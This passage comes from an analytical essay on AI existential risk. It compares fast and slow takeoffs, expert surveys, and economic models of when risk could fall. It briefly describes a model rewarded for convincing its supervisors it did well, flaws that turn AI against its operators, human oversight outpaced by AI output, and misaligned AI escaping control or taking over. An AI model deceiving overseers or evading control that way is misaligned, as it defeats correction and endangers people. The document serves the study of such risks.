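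In a hypothetical example, the chance of a fast takeoff is 40%, and the risk of an existential catastrophe is 25% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. Fast takeoffs then contribute 0.4 × 25% = 10 percentage points of risk, and slow ones contribute 0.6 × 10% = 6 points, for a total of 16%. The fast-world share is 10/16, or 62.5%. If every takeoff were slow, the total risk would be 10%, so the avoidable share is 6/16, or 37.5%.

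The two figures differ because a slow takeoff is dangerous too. Of the 10 points that fast takeoffs contribute, 4 would remain at the lower speed, perhaps because a war or a pandemic would have happened anyway. In general, if q is the chance of a fast takeoff, f the risk if it is fast and s the risk if it is slow,

fast-world share = qf / (qf + (1 − q)s)

avoidable share = q(f − s) / (qf + (1 − q)s).

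| Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Total risk | Fast-world share | Avoidable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 16% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | 11.2% | 89% | 82% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 10% | 15% | 13% | 31% | −15% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 11.5% | 22% | 13% |

If the risk is 25% at either speed, 40% of catastrophes still happen in fast-takeoff worlds because 40% of worlds have fast takeoffs, but slowing down would not reduce the risk. If slow takeoffs are more dangerous, slowing down increases the risk and the avoidable share is negative.

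The fast-world share helps people decide which circumstances to prepare for. A laboratory that can rehearse only one kind of emergency should want to know whether catastrophes mostly happen while AI is improving week by week. The avoidable share is the right figure for people who might change the speed, such as legislators considering a limit on automated AI research. In the example, even a perfect limit would remove only 37.5% of the risk, so legislators who relied on the fast-world share of 62.5% would overestimate its effect.

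How much existential risk an AI-empowered project can remove depends on what it does with its AI. If it only prevents other groups from setting off fast takeoffs, it turns fast-takeoff worlds into slow ones and removes at most 6 of the 16 points. If it also uses its AI to detect engineered viruses and verify arms treaties, it can reduce the other 10.

The avoidable share also depends on the assumption that slowing a fast takeoff would lower its risk to the 10% of a slow one. But takeoff may be fast because powerful AI is easy to build, and that could be dangerous at any speed. If fast-takeoff worlds still carried an 18% risk after being slowed down, the total would fall only from 16% to 13.2%, and the avoidable share would be 17.5%.

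### How speed could raise the risk

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks the reader to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

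If everything accelerated equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But faster machines don't make people think faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, a rule that may have delayed the authorization of a COVID vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another way to picture the problem, as a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

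Time matters most for mistakes that people discover by using a system. Suppose a model has a flaw that will eventually turn it against its operators, and each six-month round of use and repair has a 50% chance of revealing it. A five-year takeoff allows ten rounds, and the flaw has about one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. A four-month takeoff is over before the first round ends. This comparison overstates the advantage of a slow takeoff, since new models bring new flaws and some flaws may stay hidden however long people look. In a 2022 interview with the newsletter Future Matters, Cotra described a training process that rewards a model for convincing its supervisors that it did well, whether or not it did. If a company's main safety measure is to train the model until bad behaviour stops appearing in tests, extra years won't help much unless researchers use them to invent better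 tests.

Oversight could also weaken. If a laboratory's staff can properly check 1,000 pieces of research a week, they can check half of the work when its AI systems produce 2,000 pieces a week, but only 0.5% when the systems produce 200,000. Other AI systems can do the checking, but then somebody has to know whether those systems are trustworthy.

Finally, the same lead gives a larger advantage in a faster takeoff. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI software currently doubles in quality every 4.5 months, so a six-month lead amounts to a factor of about 2.5. If quality doubled every two weeks, it would double thirteen times in six months, putting the leader about 8,000 times ahead. Doublings that fast might not last for six months, but even two months of them would put the leader sixteen times ahead. Rivals could then no longer restrain a leader who made a mistake or tried to seize power.

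These are good reasons to think that f is larger than s, but they don't show by how much. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that rapid progress would bring distinctive problems because human decisions would struggle to keep up. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

### How catastrophe could happen slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI development could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance or openly hostile AI. People would gradually lose influence over the systems that run their societies, because current trends and incentives already push that way.

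Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarize the mechanism behind one such argument. Economies, states and cultures have always needed people's labour, thinking and consent, which gives ordinary people power because they can strike, refuse to buy or vote a government out. As AI replaces people in these roles, that power weakens. For example, a general strike would put little pressure on a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages and relies on machines for its police.

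The 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces an economic version. Capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic needs. Nobody intends this and no single system causes it, so there is no dangerous model for a safety team to find and switch off. Most of the protection has to come later, from how society integrates AI and provides for people.

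Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a more general contrast between two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that it comes from many smaller disruptions that interact and gradually push society past critical thresholds. For instance, years of disinformation and cyberattacks might leave a country too divided and fragile to recover from a crisis it would once have survived.

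These accounts are troubling because extra time may not help. A slow takeoff reduces risk if people notice the danger and have a reason to act on it. But a company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI makes money at every step, and companies that refuse may go out of business. There may also be no dramatic accident that persuades everyone to stop.

On the other hand, a loss of influence is reversible for a long time. Over thirty years, voters would have many chances to change the tax system or ban automated policing, as long as they still had the power to do so. No one has shown where the critical thresholds are, either. Inequality and disinformation can do enormous damage without coming close to permanently destroying humanity's potential, so the step from serious harm to existential catastrophe is the weakest part of the accumulative argument.

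*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if AI keeps improving without interruption, an intelligence explosion may arrive long before several decades of erosion are complete. The slow route would then matter mainly for its earlier effects, such as leaving governments too weak to respond to the takeoff.

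Misuse and war don't depend on a fast takeoff either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the danger of AI that pursues its own goals from that of accidents and misuse, and gives the example of a model that helps more people make highly lethal pathogens. That requires a competent model and a determined group, but no sudden leap in capability. Solving the control problem wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI that does what its user intends would also do what a terrorist intends. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

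For dangers like these, a slow takeoff may be worse, because it lasts longer. If misuse and war together carried a 1% risk each year until advanced AI provided good defences, a two-year transition would carry a risk of about 2% and a twenty-year transition about 18%. This assumes that the defences arrive and that the yearly risk is the same at either speed. Neither is certain. In a fast takeoff, rivals who fear being left behind might be more likely to start a war.

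The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Magnus Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, objects to treating loss of control over AI as bad and continued control as good, because people who stayed in control could also create vast amounts of suffering. He cites Brian Tomasik, another writer on future suffering, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled advanced AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Anyone who shares this view will expect less benefit from a slow takeoff, since much of its appeal is that it keeps people in charge.

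### Does AI dominance make fast takeoff the priority?

In another essay, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding criticizes moving too quickly from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that technical safety research aimed at fast takeoffs is the best way to prevent bad outcomes. Vinding argues that the premise supports many other conclusions equally well, though he doesn't think this one is necessarily unreasonable.

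AI could take many decades, or even centuries, to become dominant. It could take the form of software, emulated brains or people who gradually enhance themselves, and it could hold power in something like a democracy. Rapid development might also be spread across a whole economy of machines, as the economist Robin Hanson argued in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which case there would be no single project to make safe.

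The usual reply is that fast takeoffs deserve priority even if they are unlikely, because more is at stake. Vinding answers that a society could also lock in bad values slowly, with equally permanent results. Work on slow scenarios may also be more likely to succeed and less likely to do accidental harm. A similar reply is that if one system is going to gain power, shaping that system could be worth more than anything else. But somebody would have to identify the system in advance, and might well choose wrongly. Laws, institutions and widely held values can influence many systems at once.

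Vinding's logical points hold up better than the accompanying forecast. Vinding doubts that rapid change is likely, partly because Moore's law is ending and supercomputers are improving more slowly, and suggests that growth in the computing power of the largest AI training runs slowed after 2018. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, report that the compute for notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 also counts against the forecast. But a higher probability of fast takeoff only raises q. It doesn't show that f is much larger than s, and Vinding mainly criticizes people who take that for granted.

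The best reply to Vinding is that mistakes in a fast takeoff are harder to correct. A slow lock-in is just as permanent once complete, but people have years to notice it and organize against it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well societies would use that extra time. If they use it well, s is small and most of the risk comes from speed, but if competition prevents them from doing so, s stays large.

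### Early attempts to divide the risk

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability of how it came about among five scenarios and an "other" category. Seventy-five replied. They published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

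Only one of the five descriptions, the "Superintelligence" scenario, mentioned speed. In it, a single hostile AI "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination". In another scenario, training accidentally produces many influence-seeking AIs, which fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In a third, AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and war made worse by AI.

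The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". These don't add up to 100%, because the medians come from different people. The average for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%, or about a sixth. Researchers probably attributed more than a sixth of AI risk to a fast takeoff, because several of the other scenarios could also happen during one. For example, a war that began because one country's AI was suddenly pulling ahead would fall under the war scenario.

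Respondents disagreed widely. For "Superintelligence", a quarter gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues note that they might have done so because they had come to expect some other catastrophe first, rather than because they had come to doubt a fast takeoff.

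The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also a problem, because it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of the survey pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases, and the researchers agreed that they should have made this clear.

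Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave another early estimate. Future Matters reported in 2022 that AI takeover accounted for roughly four fifths of the group's estimate of overall AI risk. The group estimated a 38% chance of existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, and a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

These numbers are hard to divide because they have different conditions. In the original Samotsvety forecasts (2022), the 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. The 25% is not, but it excludes worlds where some other catastrophe comes before sufficiently advanced AI. Dividing the 25% by the 38% gives 66%. If we first multiply the 38% by the group's 73% chance of AGI by 2100, we get 28% and a takeover share of about 90%. Four fifths is between the two, but neither method is really valid. Only eleven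 people took part, and their estimates of takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Among the five who hadn't been heavily involved in the effective altruism movement before joining, the combined estimate was 14%.

More importantly, AI could take over without a fast takeoff, since misaligned systems might take thirty years to gain control. The four-fifths figure is evidence that these forecasters worried more about misaligned AI than about misuse or war, but it isn't evidence about the speed of takeoff.

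*Big Picture AI Safety*, a collection of interviews with people in the field from the same period, when GPT-4 was a leading model, found something similar. The most common account of an existential disaster was takeover by unaligned AI, but some of those interviewed rejected its assumptions and emphasized extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment and failing institutions instead. In Field's (2025) survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one respondent said the top misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI and not from slow harms that accumulate, though a single reply can't show how common this view is.

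### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks, a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no additional measures. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasons between rounds.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
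|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

Those five figures add up to almost 90%, and there are nineteen other risks, so the figures can't be separate shares of one total. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated, and say they didn't ask for the chance that at least one would happen. Some of the categories also overlap. An AI that helps design a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

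The definition of catastrophic harm was also very broad. It included more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in financial losses, which humanity could easily survive. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. So the study is evidence that experts take several kinds of AI risk seriously, but we can't use it to calculate any share of existential risk.

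The experts also estimated how large the risks would be if governments and organizations took practical, cost-effective measures. Their estimates fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 16.6% to 7% for competition, and from 18% to 11% for concentration of power. The largest falls were among risks that had started high, but it's unclear from the study whether the experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or the risks simply had further to fall.

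*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey from May and June 2026, comes closest to estimating f and s. The institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They answered for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and is still a capable assistant, and for one in which it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans.

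| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are median answers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules. The same experts attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

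To turn these numbers into shares, we also need the probability of each world. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists between October 2025 and February 2026 how likely very similar scenarios were. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. The published highlights of the risk survey don't include a risk estimate for moderate progress, so I use three possible values in the next table.

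| Assumed risk by 2100 if progress is moderate | Total risk | Share in rapid-progress worlds | Share avoidable if progress were slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 45% | 36% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 31% | 56% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 20% | 71% |

On these figures, rapid-progress worlds account for between a fifth and a little under half of the risk, and slow progress everywhere would avoid between about a third and 70% of it. The avoidable share can be larger than the share in rapid-progress worlds because slowing down also makes the moderate worlds safer. The results depend heavily on the economists' probabilities, which predate METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the chance of rapid progress were 28%, and the other two probabilities kept the same ratio to each other, the middle estimate of the rapid-progress share would rise from 31% to 52%.

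This calculation is too rough to rely on. It combines the medians of one group with the averages of another. It counts recoverable disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, but leaves out a permanent tyranny that kills nobody. Rapid progress by 2030 also isn't the same as a fast takeoff. AI might reach human level in 2030 and take another ten years to become far superhuman, or it might progress slowly until 2034 and then improve explosively. But the calculation does make it harder to argue that nearly all the risk comes from a fast takeoff, because on these forecasts a large part of the risk remains even if progress is slow everywhere.

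### Why the categories overlap

"Fast takeoff" describes how quickly AI advances, while misalignment, misuse and war are possible causes of an existential catastrophe. Any of these causes could operate in a fast or slow takeoff, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Cause | During a fast takeoff | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | One system escapes its developers' control within weeks | Many systems gain influence over decades until nobody can remove them |
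| Misuse | A group obtains a new weapon before anyone has a defence | A group uses a widely available model to make a pathogen |
| War | A state bombs a rival's computers to stop it pulling ahead | Two states blunder into nuclear war through automated weapons |
| Loss of influence | Workers and voters lose their power within a year | They lose it over two generations |

If a survey offers "fast takeoff" and "war" as alternatives, respondents have to choose one for the bombing of a rival's computers, even though it could fit both. *Dimensional Characterization* avoids this problem by describing each risk along several dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how many AI systems are involved. Speed could be another dimension.

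People also disagree about what "fast" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasters typically use "slow takeoff" for continuous, observable progress, even if it accelerates sharply, and "fast takeoff" for sudden gains that come faster than outsiders can observe them. A smooth rise from human-level to far superhuman AI over five months could count as slow in that usage, but it is fast by the calendar definition used here. Two respondents who expect the same events could therefore give opposite answers.

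Other disagreements are about what will happen. People who expect a frightening but survivable accident to bring in strict rules will think a slow takeoff fairly safe, unless they also expect competition to undermine those rules. People who think nuclear war is likely whatever happens to AI will attribute less of the total existential risk to a fast takeoff. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of existential risk, better forecasts of takeoff speed would resolve less of the disagreement than people hope.

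### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would define takeoff by calendar time, for example as the number of months between an AI that can replace a company's human researchers and one that far surpasses the best experts at almost everything. It would ask each respondent for the chance that this takes less than a year, one to five years, or longer, and for the risk of existential catastrophe in each case. Researchers could then calculate both shares for each respondent before taking a median, which avoids mixing one group's probabilities with another's. The Forecasting Research Institute already calculates AI's share of total catastrophic risk this way.

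Estimating the effect of slowing a takeoff would require a separate question. Respondents could imagine a world heading for a six-month takeoff and estimate how much the risk would fall if an enforceable agreement stretched the takeoff to five years. That reduction might be much smaller than the difference between their risk estimates for naturally fast and naturally slow takeoffs. Asking about a slowdown caused by a chip shortage would also be useful, because a shortage could slow everyone equally, while an agreement might restrain only the groups that obey it.

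Respondents should be able to name more than one cause for each catastrophe, and then say which causes it could have happened without. The definition should include permanent losses of human potential as well as extinction, and respondents should estimate each separately, since people who fear gradual disempowerment often don't expect everyone to die. The sample should include specialists in war, pandemics and political institutions, because s depends at least as much on their subjects as on AI.

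Finally, the researchers should ask how much risk would remain if a project permanently prevented every fast takeoff but did nothing else. None of these surveys included this question, although most people considering an AI-empowered project need that number more than any other.

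## How much would it be worth to end the risk period?

A project that ends the risk period protects the people alive at the time and everyone who might live after them. The value of protecting later generations depends mostly on what other dangers they will face, since preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow.

### If the risk never changes

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this precise with a simple model, which builds on work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, as Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, sets it out, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r_c. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

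v(1 − r_c) + v(1 − r_c)² + v(1 − r_c)³ + … = v(1 − r_c)/r_c.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r_c. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r_c)/r_c, which add up to v/r_c. The gain is therefore

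f × r_c × v/r_c = fv.

A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%, because the level of risk cancels out. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the cut protects by the same factor. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

That is still a lot, because v is a century of life for the whole human population. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. In some of them, spending 1% of GDP every year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. So a good case for reducing existential risk can rest on the interests of people already alive. Thorstad is arguing against the stronger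 claim that reducing it is astronomically more important than, say, reducing poverty.

Thorstad also tries several more generous versions of the model. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth 0.5v, and if it grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5v. If value stays constant but the cut applies to every century's risk, it is worth about 0.56v. Even a 90% cut in every century is worth only 45v, because a risk of 2% per century would still end humanity after about 50 centuries on average.

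### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives this period.

In the simplest version, this century has risk r_c and every later century has a much lower risk, r_L. Surviving this century is then worth v/r_L, so the future is worth (1 − r_c)v/r_L. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × r_c × v/r_L.

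| | 20% risk in every century | 20% this century, 0.1% afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 4v | 800v |
| Gain from a 10% cut this century | 0.1v | 20v |

The risk this century and the reduction in it are the same in both columns. The gain is 200 times larger in the second column only because risk there falls after this century.

A project that caused the fall in risk, moving the world from the first column to the second, would be worth 796v. Even a 1% chance of doing this is worth about 8v, which is 80 times the value of a guaranteed 10% cut in a world where the risk never falls. The case for ending the risk period therefore depends on whether a large and lasting fall in risk is achievable.

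Risk also has to fall soon. The next table shows how the value of a 10% cut in risk this century depends on how long the 20% risk lasts. The first row follows from the formula above, and the others are Thorstad's.

| Length of the perilous period | 1% risk afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
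| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterward.

Temporary safety is also worth much less than permanent safety. Suppose risk drops to 0.1% after this century, stays there for a thousand years and then returns to 20%. The 10% cut is then worth about 0.3v, compared with 20v if safety is permanent. If safety lasts ten thousand years, the cut is worth about 2v. A system that kept the world safe for a thousand years, longer than nearly every government in history has lasted, would provide less than 2% of the gain from permanent safety.

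### Could risk fall and stay low?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity would need an average risk of less than about two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years. Ord estimates the risk for this century at one in six.

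One reason for hope is that humanity might become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who has grown strong before growing prudent, and suggests that civilization could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. A country with 5% of the world's people has a reason to protect that 5%, so uniting the world would make survival at most twenty times as important to whoever was deciding. This reply is weaker than it looks, because policy doesn't have to respond in proportion to the stakes, and because a unified world would have no arms races, which cause some of the risk. But Thorstad is right that Ord doesn't give a mechanism, and a general improvement in public reasoning would hardly be enough.

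Institutions might help control risk for a few centuries. For example, a treaty organization with inspectors could perhaps keep dangerous laboratories closed for as long as its members supported it. But Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today could still be controlling risk millions of years from now, and we have little reason to disagree based on the institutions that exist.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at only about one in 10,000 per century. Most of the danger comes from human technology. A superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars, and a ship could carry an engineered virus there.

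AI is the most promising candidate for ending the risk period. Unlike a human institution, an AI system could in principle keep the same aims indefinitely, watch for dangerous projects everywhere and design defences as quickly as anyone designed weapons. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. His doubts about wisdom and space settlement therefore don't refute the version of the time of perils hypothesis that matters most for an AI-empowered project.

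A year later, *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), from the research organization Rethink Priorities, broke that version down into 18 premises, five of which concern the fall in risk. Aligned AI would have to be able to solve the other existential risks. It would also have to stop anyone from deploying misaligned AI, remain aligned indefinitely and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. The fifth premise is that no unknown danger catches everyone by surprise.

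All five are doubtful. AI might make an engineered pandemic easier to cause than to stop, and then the only protection could be more surveillance than people would accept. Great-power wars may be harder to prevent than asteroid impacts, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers might also have to limit a system's abilities to keep it safe, leaving it too weak to handle the other risks.

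Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give this version of the time of perils a low probability, and that people who rely on it may have to base their decisions on chances below 1%. For example, if all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance of all being true would be 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking this number seriously, since the premises are correlated and some may not be necessary.

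The calculation also understates the chance that risk will fall, because most of the premises concern other things, such as how dangerous AI is now, whether future lives will be good and how to count them. If the five relevant premises each have a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about 24%, and correlation between them would probably raise it. In the two-column example above, a 24% chance that risk later falls makes the 10% cut worth about 4.8v. If each premise has a 50% chance, the chance that all five hold is about 3% and the cut is worth about 0.7v. Both values are well below 20v but well above the 0.1v that applies if risk never falls.

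*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues from the other direction, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Anyone who accepts this, and also thinks the present risk is high, must give some chance to the risk falling a lot and staying low, because humanity couldn't otherwise survive that long. But ignorance about the next billion years is a poor reason to expect any particular outcome, and it isn't evidence about whether a project could make the risk fall.

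A lasting fall in risk is possible, but there is no good evidence that it is likely. The other mechanisms look too weak or too slow, so hopes of ending the danger rest largely on AI, which also causes much of it.

### Would faster progress shorten the danger?

If humanity is passing through a dangerous period, one response is to get through it quickly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

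They begin by assuming that the yearly risk, δ, depends only on the overall level of technology, A. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where

X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

Each level of technology adds to X its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years humanity spends there, so passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the amount it adds. Stopping at one level forever makes catastrophe certain eventually, because even a small yearly risk adds up without limit.

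Speed helps only if the later stages are safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect this. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Let x be the fraction of its maximum possible consumption that a society allows itself, with the rest given up for safety. The yearly risk is then

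δ = k × A^a × x^b,

where k, a and b are positive constants. At first it isn't worth giving anything up, so risk rises with technology. Later the sacrifices grow quickly enough to bring risk down. The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

In this model, long-run survival is possible only if two conditions hold. First, b must be greater than a, so that a society can spend the gains from new technology on safety and become safer without consuming less than before. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall fast enough as people get richer. In one simulation with a present risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving forever is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

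Thorstad criticized an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption as the source of risk, when most of the danger from AI and engineered viruses comes from technology. The 2024 version puts technology first, and its authors think this avoids the problem. Thorstad also objected that money can't always buy safety, and this objection still has some force. Equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, so developing it might increase the risk.

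The argument for speed also assumes that protection keeps pace with other technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which safety policies and tools improve at a rate set by calendar time, however fast other technology advances. The yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance is zero. A fast takeoff could resemble this case, because treaties and safety standards might not speed up along with AI.

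Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion also depends on good policy, and they accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse it. The planner in their model weighs consumption against safety on behalf of everyone, but real companies and governments compete. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race to build AGI. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the early draft, argued similarly that a rich country that fears conquest may still build dangerous weapons, however little it needs more consumption.

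The type of risk matters too. *State vs. step risk*, a forum reference entry, defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a condition and a step risk as one that comes from moving to a new one. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, which grows with each year. Switching on the first superintelligent system is a step risk, and waiting a year doesn't increase it. Dewey's survival argument counts projects instead of years, so it describes step risks.

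For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly risk depends on the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the time spent exposed to it, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. Good policy can make speed safer than this, but that result depends partly on the model's assumption that one safety measure can protect many experiments at once. This is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory needs. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero, although it can be limited when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous.

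Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. Their main result is about speeding up technology in general, and an intelligence explosion would speed up one dangerous technology far more than the rest. Some readers have still drawn much stronger conclusions. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! about the 2024 version of their paper, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

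For AI, much depends on how people use the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an 18-month takeoff with both state risk and step risk. Slowing down alone adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, but safety research can lower both. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the alternative plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development schedule up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples by the end of that year, so it can then keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Nobody has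 measured how productive safety research is, so the size of this improvement is hypothetical.

We can still compare the two effects roughly. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. If ten more years of safety work would reduce AI risk from 10% to 8%, the delay is worth it. The 0.1% figure is uncertain, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks it is at least ten times too high. If he is right, even a very small improvement in AI safety would justify waiting.

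A better argument for speed is that aligned AI could deal with other dangerous technologies before they arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the combined risk from those technologies at about 8% and the risk from AI at about 10%. If humanity faces the other technologies first and then AI, its chance of surviving both is 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83%. If AI comes first and removes all the other risks, the chance is 90%. But this advantage disappears if hurrying raises AI risk from 10% to about 17%, which could easily happen if the control problem takes time to solve.

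### Ending one risk or all of them

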